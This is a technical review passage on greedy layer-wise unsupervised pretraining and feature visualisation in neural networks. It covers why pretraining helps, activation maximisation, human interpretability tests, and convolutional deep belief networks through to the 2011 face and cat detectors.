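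The researchers found that the greedy schedule was not essential. They trained all the layers at the same time, combining the layers' unsupervised objectives with the supervised objective for the whole network, and reached 1.6% error on MNIST with Boltzmann machines and 1.5% with autoencoders. In a follow-up, they got the best results by turning off the unsupervised objectives for a final period of fine-tuning.

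### Better optimisation or better generalisation

Bengio and colleagues at first thought that pretraining mostly helped optimisation. They reasoned that gradient descent from random weights gets stuck at a poor solution, and that pretraining starts it near a good one. But one of their own results seemed to contradict this. All five networks classified the training images almost perfectly, whereas some should have failed if gradient descent had got stuck.

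Their answer was that the top two layers can fit the training images by themselves, even if the layers below pass them a nearly random transformation of the input, so they limited the top layer to 20 units. The network without pretraining then made errors on 0.59% of the training images, and the pretrained networks made none. They took this as confirmation of their explanation.

The rival explanation is that pretraining acts as a regulariser, restricting how a network can fit its training data and so improving its performance on new data. Training error should fall if pretraining helps optimisation. If pretraining regularises instead, training error should stay the same or rise while test error falls.

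Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 top units and got the opposite result. The earlier experiment used early stopping, which ends training when the error on a validation set stops improving. Early stopping is a regulariser, and it may have halted the non-pretrained networks before they finished fitting the data. When Erhan and colleagues let training continue, the pretrained networks had a higher training error and a lower test error than the non-pretrained ones.

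Several of their other experiments also favour the regularisation explanation. They trained 400 networks with pretraining and 400 without, each from a different random start. At equal training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had lower test loss. When the researchers varied the width of the hidden layers from 25 to 800 units, pretraining helped wide networks and hurt narrow ones, as one would expect if it acts as a restriction, since narrow networks already have little freedom. In a network with three hidden layers, pretraining more of the layers raised the final training error but improved performance on new images.

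They also ruled out the simpler explanation that pretraining helps only by making the starting weights larger. To test this, they recorded the distribution of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights from it. With two hidden layers, the test error was 1.77% from ordinary random weights, 1.69% from the redrawn weights and 1.37% from the pretrained weights. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the particular combination of weights. Penalties on large weights, a standard form of regularisation, did not produce nearly as large a gain.

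The regularisation account has difficulty explaining why pretraining still helps when data are plentiful. An ordinary regulariser matters less as training examples accumulate, because overfitting becomes less likely. Erhan and colleagues used a program that distorts MNIST digits to produce an almost unlimited supply of new ones. Some networks had 10 million supervised updates, and others had 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million supervised ones. The advantage of pretraining did not shrink. With one hidden layer, a pretrained network even had a lower training error than one without pretraining, as the optimisation account predicts.

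Their proposed reconciliation is that pretraining determines the region where gradient descent ends up. Small weights keep σ in its nearly straight middle section, where the network can still change direction easily. As the weights grow, σ bends more and the network becomes less able to leave its region, so whatever comes first in training has a lasting influence. With few examples, many solutions fit the training data and pretraining favours the ones that generalise, so its effect looks like regularisation. With very many examples, fitting the training data and generalising are almost the same thing, so a good starting region lowers both training and test error.

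To test this, the researchers replaced one block of a million examples at a time in a training run of 10 million, drawing each block ten times, and measured how much the finished network's outputs varied. The earliest examples affected the outputs more than those in the middle, and pretraining reduced the variation. The last examples also had a large effect, which the researchers attribute to the constant step size.

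The regularising effect on ordinary MNIST, found across hundreds of networks, is better established than the result on unlimited digits, for which the researchers trained each kind of network from only one random start. They also limited their conclusion to classifiers. Other work had found that in deep autoencoders with a narrow middle layer, pretraining greatly reduced the training error as well, which points to an optimisation effect.

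### What fine-tuning does to the features

Anyone who describes the units in a pretrained layer and then fine-tunes the network needs to know whether the descriptions still apply. Erhan and colleagues compared pictures of the same units before and after fine-tuning in a deep belief network with three hidden layers, trained on the distorted digits. They drew the weights for the first layer and used activation maximisation for the second and third.

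After pretraining, the first-layer units looked like detectors for strokes, the second-layer units like detectors for parts of digits, and the third-layer units like detectors for whole digits. Most of them looked much the same after fine-tuning with 7.5 million supervised updates, and the weights kept their signs. The first layer changed least and the third layer most.

Erhan and colleagues made the same kind of pictures for a network trained only on labels. Its first layer also had local features, but the researchers found its second and third layers less interpretable than those of the pretrained network. This directly but weakly supports the idea that greedy unsupervised stages can keep the upper layers interpretable. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, without asking other people to describe the units or checking whether a description predicted a unit's response to new images.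 They also warn that one picture cannot show every pattern a unit responds to.

Small visible changes can greatly affect accuracy. When Larochelle and colleagues began fine-tuning a pretrained network, its test error fell quickly. They suggest that pretraining brings the weights close to a good solution, but not close enough for good classification. A unit's picture may therefore look the same while its effect on the network's answer changes. On this evidence, a description of a first-layer unit will probably still hold after fine-tuning, but descriptions of third-layer units need rechecking.

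The stability of the lower layers may also depend on the kind of network. Erhan and colleagues attribute this stability to large weights and the function σ, which keep the network in one region, but modern networks mostly use other functions.

Pretraining does not guarantee a readable first layer either. Larochelle and colleagues plotted the first-layer weights of a Boltzmann machine and an autoencoder trained on the same digits. Both learned local features, but some of the autoencoder's units had fine, rapidly alternating patterns across the whole image. Changing a Boltzmann machine's assumed pixel distribution also produced strikingly different features.

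### Why greedy pretraining fell out of use

The networks without pretraining in these experiments started from weights that made learning difficult. Erhan and colleagues drew each weight at random between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. These weights have a variance of 1/(3k), and the slope of σ is at most 1/4. If all the layers are equally wide, the error signal that backpropagation sends down at the start of training shrinks by a factor of at least about √(3 × 16) ≈ 7 at each layer. After three layers it is more than 300 times weaker. Pretraining avoided this problem because each stage learned from its own reconstruction error.

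Researchers soon found simpler remedies. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed choosing the range of the starting weights so that signals keep roughly the same size as they pass up and down the network. Rectified units, which compute max(0, x) and have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, also became common. If about half the units are active and the weights have a variance of 2/k, the error signal's variance is multiplied by ½ × k × 2/k = 1 at each layer, so on average it doesn't shrink. Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported in 2011 that deep networks of rectified units could reach their best performance without unsupervised pretraining when they had large labelled data sets.

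In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a deep convolutional network trained end to end on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, without unsupervised pretraining. More labels alone might not have been enough, because pretraining had still helped networks of sigmoid units even after they had trained on millions of labelled digits. Rectified linear units and new ways of setting the starting weights removed much of the difficulty that pretraining had been correcting.

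Architecture also mattered more than pretraining for images. *Representation learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2013) reports that a convolutional network held the MNIST record among methods free to use the layout of the pixels, with an error rate of 0.27%. The best pretrained network in the 2006 comparison had an error rate of 1.2%.

Greedy pretraining was also laborious because researchers had to choose a size, step size and training time for each stage. Larochelle and colleagues note that under their procedure, choosing the settings for a network with four hidden layers meant first training networks with one, two and three.

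### What remains in current pretraining

Learning from unlabelled data before fine-tuning on a particular task is now standard, especially for language models. A form of the denoising objective survives in models that predict hidden parts of their input. Google's 2018 language model BERT learned by predicting hidden words in a passage, and masked autoencoders for images learn by filling in missing patches, often three-quarters of the picture. Other language models predict the next word, so their targets also come from the data.

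Training one layer at a time has mostly disappeared, though Mansur and Zylberberg's four-layer network is an exception. Current networks usually learn end to end, so their middle layers have no reconstruction task of their own. In a greedy stack of autoencoders, each layer has to preserve enough detail to rebuild the one below, whether or not that detail will be useful. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* describes a way to relax this requirement without giving up denoising. Extra connections carry detail directly from the encoder to the decoder, so the higher layers can discard it and represent more abstract features.

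## Finding what an upper-layer unit responds to

A researcher can draw a first-layer unit's weights as an image because each weight applies to a pixel. This doesn't work for a second-layer unit, whose weights apply to the outputs of first-layer units. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) compared three ways to visualize what upper-layer units respond to in greedily trained stacks.

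### Three ways to draw a unit

Activation maximisation keeps the trained weights fixed and searches for the image that gives a chosen unit the largest total input:

x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here hᵢⱼ is the total input to unit i of layer j before the function σ is applied, and θ is the network's weights and biases. The norm of the image, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the images in the data set. Without this constraint, the search could raise a first-layer unit's total input without limit by scaling up the pixel values.

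For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, the total input is b + w·x. Among inputs of length ρ, the total is largest when x = ρw/‖w‖, so activation maximisation reproduces the usual drawing of the weights. The four-pixel edge detector from the Boltzmann machine example has weights of 2.5 on the left and −2.5 on the right, a bias of −2, and ‖w‖ = 5. If ρ = 2, its best input has a 1 in each left pixel and a −1 in each right pixel, for a total of −2 + 10 = 8. A real edge, with 1s on the left and 0s on the right, gives a total of 3. Erhan and colleagues allowed impossible pixel values like −1 because keeping the values between 0 and 1 made the pictures worse.

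Upper-layer units have no such formula, so the search goes step by step. It starts from an image of random pixels and uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the unit's total input. It then changes the pixels to raise the total, rescales the image to norm ρ, and repeats until the total stops rising.

A simpler method is to look up the training images that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues point out that a person must then decide how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one activated the unit.

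Their second method, sampling, works only in a deep belief network. It keeps a single hidden unit switched on, much as Hinton and colleagues kept a label on to generate digits. The network alternately updates that unit's layer and the layer below, and every 100 rounds it passes the state down to the pixels to produce an image. The images vary, and a researcher can inspect them one by one or average them.

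The third method, which Honglak Lee and colleagues had already used, draws a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer drawings. If the unit gives weight vₖ to first-layer unit k, whose own weights are wₖ, its picture is Σₖ vₖwₖ. Erhan and colleagues included only the 100 most strongly connected first-layer units, a number they chose by eye. The method is fast, but it treats σ as linear.

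A small example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose a second-layer unit gives a weight of 1 to each of two edge detectors, the one above and another with the opposite weights and the same bias. An edge with ink on the left produces activations of 0.953 and 0.001, and an edge with ink on the right swaps these values. Either edge gives the second-layer unit an input of about 0.954, while an empty square gives it 0.238, so the unit detects vertical edges of both kinds. Adding up the two detectors' drawings gives a blank picture because their weights cancel. Activation maximisation finds one kind of edge or the other, depending on where the search starts. Sampling could produce both kinds, but their average would be an even grey.

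### What the pictures showed

Erhan and colleagues trained deep belief networks and stacks of denoising autoencoders, each with three hidden layers. They used one data set of 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits and another of 100,000 patches of nature photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. For the digits, they made the pictures of what units respond to before any fine-tuning with labels.

Units in higher layers responded to more complicated patterns, which looked like combinations of the patterns that lower-layer units responded to. On the digits, the patterns for some third-layer units resembled rough digits. On the photographs, the autoencoder stack had edge detectors in its first layer and some corner detectors in its second and third layers.

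In the deep belief network trained on photographs, the second layer looked more readable than the first, at least by eye. The first-layer weights did not look like clean edge detectors, and the researchers write that they might have dismissed the model on that evidence. Yet the second layer contained a mixture of edge detectors and units that respond to regular stripes. A first layer may split a simple pattern among many untidy units that the next layer recombines. The researchers also suggest that the step size used in contrastive divergence affects which features a Boltzmann machine learns, so the untidy first layer may not be typical of the method.

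To see whether the pictures depended on the random starting image, Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine different starts. Most of the nine gave roughly the same picture, with similar response strengths. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's response is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. They also measured how strongly each unit's picture activated the other units, after correcting for units that respond to almost everything. Each picture mostly activated its own unit. This shows that the units differ from one another, but not that they respond to anything a person could name.

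The methods gave related but different pictures of the second layer of a deep belief network. On digits, the average of the samples nearly always looked like a digit or two digits superimposed. Activation maximisation gave sharper pictures that looked more like parts of digits. Adding up the drawings recovered only some of those parts. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit better, since a sampled image also depends on the other active units. They had no objective way to decide which method was right.

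The consistency also disappeared when the researchers enlarged the photograph patches to 20 by 20 pixels. Different starting points no longer led to a single best image, and the average of the samples was no longer meaningful. The researchers suspect that the methods worked on digits and small patches because those images are simple. The favourable results were limited to inputs of at most 784 pixels, and to 144 pixels for photographs.

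### What one strongest input leaves out

A picture of the input that activates a unit most shows what produces its peak response, but most images activate the unit far less. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the concern that such pictures miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum response.

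Under the norm constraint, the image that most activates a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights, so it determines how the unit ranks every other image. This is not guaranteed in upper layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that two neural-network units can share the same strongest and weakest inputs, and the same responses to them, while behaving very differently on other inputs. Someone who knew only those inputs and responses could not reliably tell whether a new image would produce a response nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The proof lets each pixel vary between 0 and 1. Under that rule, the guarantee fails even for a linear unit with several inputs, because the image that activates it most reveals the sign of each weight but not its size.

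However, the proof shows only that some network can behave this way. Trained units may behave more regularly, which researchers can check by measuring responses around the peak. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) did this in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* for greedily trained stacks of up to three autoencoders. They gave each unit a threshold that its response exceeded for about 1% of random inputs. For video patches that activated the unit strongly, they measured how often its response stayed above the threshold in the five frames before and after. A unit that did so in 20% of those frames would score 0.20/0.01 = 20.

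Scores rose with depth, even when the researchers retrained the best network of each depth 100 times. The deeper networks tolerated rotation better and shifts of position slightly less well. But the gain from depth was much smaller than the gain from changing the penalties on weights and activity in a single layer, which raised the average score from 25.88 to 32.41. High scores also do not guarantee readable units, since networks with fine, rapidly alternating weights scored well too. Goodfellow and colleagues then tried a form of the selectivity test, measuring the mutual information between hidden units and labelled object categories. None of their networks did well, because the upper units had fairly stable responses but did not correspond to the labelled objects.

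Another option is to show how the best image can change without weakening the response. *Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2010 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, used a different kind of pretraining. Its accompanying page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, shows these changes beside the best image. But according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the permitted changes in higher layers are too complex for a simple approximation around the peak.

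### Units with several meanings

A unit may respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. For example, a clear picture of a dog's snout would be an accurate but incomplete description of a unit that also responds to car wheels.

The nine random starts provide some evidence against this for the 2009 networks, because a unit with two peaks that were equally easy to reach should have produced two different pictures. They cannot rule out a weaker peak or one that few starts lead to. Erhan and colleagues proposed displaying every distinct solution when a search finds more than one, although their main pictures show only the strongest.

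Real images can also reveal the missing meanings. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and looks for different concepts among them. Including more regions brings in weaker responses and may reveal more concepts, because a unit may respond to different concepts at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that most polysemantic units in the language model GPT-2 had different average activations for different concepts, with limited overlap. If image units behave similarly, the strongest examples will mostly show one meaning.

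### Who chooses the pictures

Researchers can also choose to show only the clearest pictures. Erhan and colleagues published pictures of 36 units from each layer of their digit networks and 144 from each layer of their photograph networks, which makes it harder to leave out unclear ones. Their descriptions are still selective, because they write that "some" third-layer units look like digits, which could mean 5 or 30 of the 36.

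Choosing units at random and asking people to predict their behaviour is a better test. Borowski and colleagues did this with Inception V1, a convolutional network trained end to end on ImageNet. Participants saw images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. When the first images were synthetic, made by activation maximisation, participants were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was reasonably high in most layers. Participants did only slightly better on channels that experts had selected as especially interpretable than on randomly selected ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that units don't have to be hand-picked to be interpretable, though the comparison had only ten participants and could easily have missed a modest difference.

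Participants did better still when they saw natural photographs that strongly or weakly activated the channel. Their accuracy rose to 92%, and they answered faster and with more confidence. They therefore learned more about a channel from the simple method of looking up examples than from the search for an ideal image.

Both percentages probably overstate how well people understood the channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, presumably because the weakly activating images let them eliminate the wrong answer.

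Colin and colleagues asked 377 participants to click where a feature appears in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. The features came from the final representations of six image models, and participants studied them using synthetic pictures, natural examples and heatmaps together. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, yet their descriptions of those features agreed less than for any other model and their clicks were the least accurate. People's sense that they understand a picture is thus a poor substitute for testing their description on new images, and the 2009 comparison relied on that sense alone.

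### Whether the pictures reflect normal behaviour

Activation maximisation has also become harder to trust as networks have grown. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that maximising activation alone often produces fine-grained artefacts, so it applies random transformations to the image after each step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) likewise added constraints because earlier images were hard to recognise. These constraints make patterns easier to see, but they also make it less certain how much of the clarity comes from the network.

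Geirhos and colleagues showed that the picture the search produces can be very different from what a unit normally responds to. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images generated during the search. The circuit left the response to photographs almost unchanged but made the search produce any picture they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

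Researchers who trained their own network have little reason to fear sabotage, so the test on an unmodified Inception V1 matters more to them. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images for the network's output units, which correspond to known classes, and compared how these images and photographs activated each layer. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, synthetic images and photographs of the same class caused activity about as different as photographs of two different classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image can therefore activate the right output unit while causing largely different activity from real photographs in most of the earlier layers.

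They recommend using such pictures only to suggest what a unit does, not to confirm it, and always alongside real examples. Nobody appears to have run their test on the 2009 stacks, which were much smaller and trained differently. But the same doubt applies to the pictures from those stacks, because they could contain pixel values that no training image had.

A newer method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), looks for an image that produces a realistic pattern of activity in the layers below the unit, instead of the strongest possible response. It takes that pattern from real image patches that activate the unit strongly, and gives less weight to activity that has little effect on the unit, such as the response to grass behind a bird's beak. In the paper's tests, which included a study with human participants, the pictures were easier to understand than those from earlier methods.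 The method reduces artificial patterns, but it doesn't show what activates the unit moderately, because the reference patches are still the strongest examples.

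## A convolutional stack that learned parts of objects

Erhan and colleagues visualized units in stacks trained only on digits or small patches of photographs. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) adapted the greedy procedure to images of about 200 by 200 pixels, large enough to show a whole object. The upper layers learned parts of faces and cars, and then something close to the whole object, without labels marking where the objects or parts were. Lee and colleagues also measured how selective the units were in each layer. These results are the best-known evidence that the units of an unsupervised greedy stack can become more meaningful with depth.

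### Weight sharing, pooling and sparsity

In an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine, every hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel, so the machine has to learn the same edge detector separately for each place an edge might appear. Lee and colleagues used a convolutional version, in which each small filter of weights applies at every position in the image. One of their first layers has 24 filters of 10 by 10 pixels. Each filter fits into a 200 by 200 image at 191 by 191 positions, so the layer has about 876,000 hidden units but only 2,400 weights. If each of those units had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 35 billion weights.

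Upper layers need to cover larger areas, and they should not have to learn a new feature whenever a part shifts by a pixel. Convolutional networks usually handle this with max-pooling, which divides each filter's responses into small blocks and passes on only the largest response in each block. That operation runs only upwards, so it doesn't suit a model that also generates images. Lee and colleagues replaced it with probabilistic max-pooling. At most one hidden unit in a block can be on at a time, and a pooling unit above the block is on exactly when one of them is. If Iⱼ is the total input to hidden unit j in the block, then

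p(hᵢ = 1 | v) = e^(Iᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Iⱼ)) and p(pooling unit off | v) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Iⱼ)).

For example, the four-pixel edge detector from the Boltzmann machine example has a total input of 3 on a vertical edge with ink on the left, and −2 where the four pixels are all ink or all empty. When a long vertical edge runs through a 2 by 2 block of positions, two positions lie on the edge and two do not. The inputs are then 3, 3, −2 and −2, and the sum of e^(Iⱼ) is about 40.4. Each position on the edge has a probability of 0.485 of being the one that switches on, and the pooling unit is on with probability 40.4/41.4 ≈ 0.976. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the same four inputs occur in different places and the pooling unit's probability does not change. The next layer therefore receives a signal that there is an edge in this area, but not its exact position.

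In an empty area, all four inputs are −2 and the pooling unit still comes on with probability 0.351, which is too often for a useful detector. Lowering the bias from −2 to −5 reduces this to 0.026, while the probability on the edge falls only to 0.668. Training encourages this selectiveness with a penalty that keeps each group's average activity close to a small target. The later paper *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011) gives the target as 0.003 for the first layer and 0.005 for the second. The penalty is needed because the layer has many times more hidden units than the image has pixels, so it could model the image by copying single pixels. Without the penalty, the first layer failed to learn oriented edges.

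### From edges to parts to objects

The researchers first trained two layers on photographs of natural scenes. The first layer learned edges at various orientations, and many of the 100 second-layer filters responded to contours, corners, angles and the boundaries of surfaces.

They then kept a first layer trained on natural scenes and trained two new layers above it on up to 100 photographs from a single category of Caltech-101, a set of object pictures in 101 categories. The second layer had 40 filters and the third had 24. Given the filter and pooling sizes they report, a second-layer unit covers about 39 by 39 pixels and a third-layer unit about 120 by 120. For faces, cars, elephants and chairs, the second layer learned features that looked like parts of the object, and the third combined these into larger structures. They report similar results for most of the other categories.

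They also trained the upper two layers on a mixture of faces, cars, aeroplanes and motorbikes. Some second-layer features were specific to one kind of object, and others were shared between several. The third-layer features were more specific, so the third layer had in effect begun to sort the images by category, even though the network was trained without labels.

A third-layer unit in these networks takes input from 14 × 14 × 40 = 7,840 pooling units, far more than the 20 inputs per unit that already looked hopeless in the earlier counting argument. The sparsity penalty reduces the difficulty. If second-layer hidden units are on 0.5% of the time, a pooling unit above four of them is on 2% of the time, so only about 160 of the 7,840 inputs are active at once. Having few active inputs makes a short description of the unit more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

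The researchers drew the second-layer features as weighted sums of first-layer filters, and nobody tested whether people could use the pictures to predict a unit's responses.

### How selective the units were

The selectivity test used three networks, one trained on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars. For every filter in every layer, the researchers measured how well its response alone could distinguish the network's own category from the other two in images not used for training.

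Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve. They rank the test images by how strongly the unit responds. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's images found so far. The area is roughly the precision averaged over the positions of the correct images. If the test set has two faces, ranked first and third, the precisions there are 1 and 2/3, and the score is about 0.83. A perfect unit scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.33 if the three categories are equally common.

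| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 ± 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.43 ± 0.19 |
| Second | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.72 ± 0.23 |
| Third | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |

These scores are averages over a layer's features, which makes them stronger evidence than pictures of the best ones. The researchers did use the class labels in deciding how to reduce each filter's map of responses to a single number. They divided the image into regions and took a high percentile of the response in each, choosing the number of regions and the percentile that gave the highest average mutual information with the labels. This probably raised all the scores somewhat, but it's unlikely to explain a rise from 0.39 to 0.95.

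The jump from the first layer to the second has a more serious problem, because the first layer learned from natural scenes and only the upper two layers had seen the category they were tested on. Some of the jump may come from training on faces rather than from depth. A first layer trained on faces would have been a useful control, although edges probably occur in both faces and cars.

Comparing the second and third layers is fairer because they learned from the same images. Scores rose from the second layer to the third by 0.09 for faces, 0.12 for motorbikes and 0.15 for cars. A third-layer unit also covers about nine times the area of a second-layer unit, and a unit that covers most of a car can score well more easily than one that covers a wheel. This partly explains the higher scores, but it isn't much of a flaw in the comparison, because covering a larger area is much of what depth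 provides in a convolutional stack.

A high score also doesn't show which part of the object a unit detects. Every face has eyes and a mouth, so an eye detector and a mouth detector could both score 0.95 for faces. So could a unit that responds to a texture common in images of faces and rare in those of cars. The scores support the claim that upper units are specific to a category, but the claim that they represent nameable parts depends on the pictures.

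For the network trained on four categories, no unit had a single correct category, so the researchers measured conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the category that remains once a unit is strongly active. It is 2 bits if all four categories are equally likely, 1 bit if two are, and about 0.24 bits if one category accounts for 97% of cases and the others for 1% each. The distribution of scores shifted towards zero with each layer. This matters for interpretability because here no one had chosen the category for the network in advance.

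### Filling in half a face

Lee and colleagues used two-way connections between all layers, whereas the original deep belief network has them only between the top two. An upper layer can therefore change the activity of a lower one while the network interprets an image. The signal from above adds to every Iⱼ in a block. In the empty area where all four inputs are −2, a signal of 3 from the layer above raises each input to 1, and the pooling unit's probability rises from 0.351 to 0.916.

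To test this, the researchers blanked out the left half of photographs of faces. After a single upward pass, the second layer hardly responded on the blank side. After 20 rounds of updates in both directions, the third layer had supplied enough context for the second layer to fill in missing parts of the face. The researchers showed selected examples and described the result as a proof of concept.

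An upper layer can thus correct a lower layer's response to a damaged image, but it cannot repair a bad filter, because the lower layer's weights stay frozen. The correction seems to matter mainly for ambiguous or incomplete images, since Lee and colleagues found that a single upward pass gave similar activity and classification accuracy in most cases.

### How much greedy training contributed

Lee and colleagues' results show that the greedy schedule was good enough to produce selective units, but not that it was the reason for the selectivity, because the researchers did not train the same network end to end for comparison. They suggest that training all the weights together, starting from the greedily trained ones, might be better.

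The evidence is clearest for sparsity, because removing it stopped the first layer from learning edges. The researchers did not run a similar test for convolution, and report only that the network would take more than 100 times as long to run without weight sharing.

*Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) offers an indirect comparison, because its networks had no convolution. Krizhevsky trained Boltzmann machines on about two million varied 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. His early attempts produced filters that looked like noise, and he got edge detectors only after training on smaller patches and then building a faster training method. He then trained a second layer of 10,000 units on the outputs of a first layer of the same size. Most second-layer units had strong positive weights to first-layer filters that resembled one another. A few had positive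 weights to edges in one direction and negative weights to the mirror image. Krizhevsky calls these features higher-level, but he reports no parts of objects. Pretraining a classifier with both layers worked no better than with one.

Both models were trained greedily, so training one layer at a time doesn't produce parts on its own. But Krizhevsky's images were also much smaller and more varied, and he displayed each second-layer unit as a list of its most strongly connected filters, which might hide a part that a combined picture would show. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of convolution.

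The choice of images may have mattered as much as the network. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, point out that the face images were aligned, similar and all from one category. They consider selecting such images a degree of supervision. If every training image has a face in the same place, eyes, noses and mouths are the most regular structures at their scale, and almost any method for detecting repeated patterns should find them. The experiment with four categories only partly answers this objection, because those images still came from a few hand-picked categories.

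Accuracy also improved with depth. Trained on 30 labelled images per category, a Caltech-101 classifier scored 60.5% using features from a first layer trained on natural scenes, and 65.4% using the second layer's features as well. The gain shows that the second layer made useful information easier to extract, but it doesn't show that the layer's units were more selective.

### Reconstructing the image instead of the layer below

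Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) argue in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* that training such stacks is fragile and impractical beyond a few layers. Each later stage is trained to reproduce only the output of the one below, so the higher layers have "an increasingly diluted connection to the input".

Suppose the second stage's reconstruction has the wrong one of two first-layer units switched on. An objective that compares activations counts two errors whether the units detect almost the same edge, in which case the image barely changes, or very different edges, in which case the image is wrong. Because the objective treats these cases the same, the second stage may use its limited number of units on details of the code that make no difference to the image. A third stage then learns from a code that already reflects those choices.

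Their remedy is to make every stage reconstruct the image itself. A stage's activations pass down through all the frozen filters below it to produce an image x̂, and the stage minimises

(λ/2)‖x̂ − x‖² + Σ|z|,

where x is the original image, z stands for the stage's activations, and λ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparse activity.

Pooling makes it difficult to reconstruct the pixels from an upper stage, because it discards the position of the strongest response. Zeiler and colleagues therefore record that position in a "switch". If a block of four responses is 0.1, 0.7, 0 and −0.2, pooling passes up 0.7 and the switch stores "second position". On the way down, the network puts 0.7 back in the second position and sets the other three to zero. With the switches held fixed, the path from an upper stage to the pixels is linear, so it is easy to calculate how each activation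 should change to reduce the error in the image.

Zeiler and colleagues changed the local objective but still trained the network greedily, one stage at a time. The error signal passes through the lower filters without changing them.

They trained four layers on 3,060 photographs from all the categories of Caltech-101 at once, which took about six hours on one computer. The first layer learned edges, the second junctions and curves, and the third more complex arrangements. In the fourth layer, where each unit covers the whole image, the pictures show fairly complete objects. A unit's strongest responses tended to come from objects of the same class or a similar shape. This goes further than the 2009 result in one respect, because they did not limit the training images to a single category or to four.

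However, the switches make the pictures harder to interpret. To draw a unit, the researchers took the training image that activated it most and projected that activation down using the switches recorded for that image. The picture therefore reflects the layout of that image as well as what the unit has learned. When they replaced the recorded positions with averages or with the centre of each block, reconstructions from the third layer became blurred or jittery, and classification accuracy dropped. They also show that one fourth-layer unit can produce quite different pictures for different images, and note that the upper activations of two images are therefore not directly comparable. A description of the unit has to cover what those pictures have in common, and the paper includes no selectivity test to help with that.

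On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, classification accuracy was 67.8% using features from the first layer, 69.8% using the fourth, and 71.0% using both, compared with 65.4% for Lee and colleagues. On a harder collection with 256 categories, the fourth layer did slightly worse than the first, at 30.1% against 31.2%, though together they reached 33.2%. The team's earlier network, in which each stage reconstructed only the layer below, had scored 66.9% on Caltech-101. The objection to that design is plausible, and the new networks did learn four useful layers. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier network also had no pooling and fewer layers, and no experiment changed the reconstruction target alone.

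Later work on the same kind of network moved away from greedy training. *Differentiable Pooling for Hierarchical Feature Learning* (2012) builds pooling into the overall objective so that all the layers can learn together. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses the downward path only to inspect a network already trained by other means.

### The face and cat detectors

The network that Le and colleagues trained in 2011 became well known for learning to detect faces and cats from unlabelled video. It repeats the same stage three times, each with filters, pooling and a step that evens out local contrast. Each stage has its own objective, which rewards it for reconstructing its input and keeping its pooled activity sparse. This structure resembles a greedy stack, but Le and colleagues state that they trained all the parameters jointly on the sum of the three objectives.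 Their result is therefore evidence about unsupervised learning in deep networks, not about training one layer at a time.

It does help answer the doubt about aligned images. The training set was 10 million frames from YouTube videos, one from each video, at 200 by 200 pixels. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of sampled patches. The network had a billion weights, not shared between positions, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

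To look for a unit that detected faces, the researchers ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit and reported the unit and threshold that best separated faces from other images. They did the same for cats and human bodies.

| Basis for the decision | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
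| Best unit in an untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches, used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit in the top layer | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

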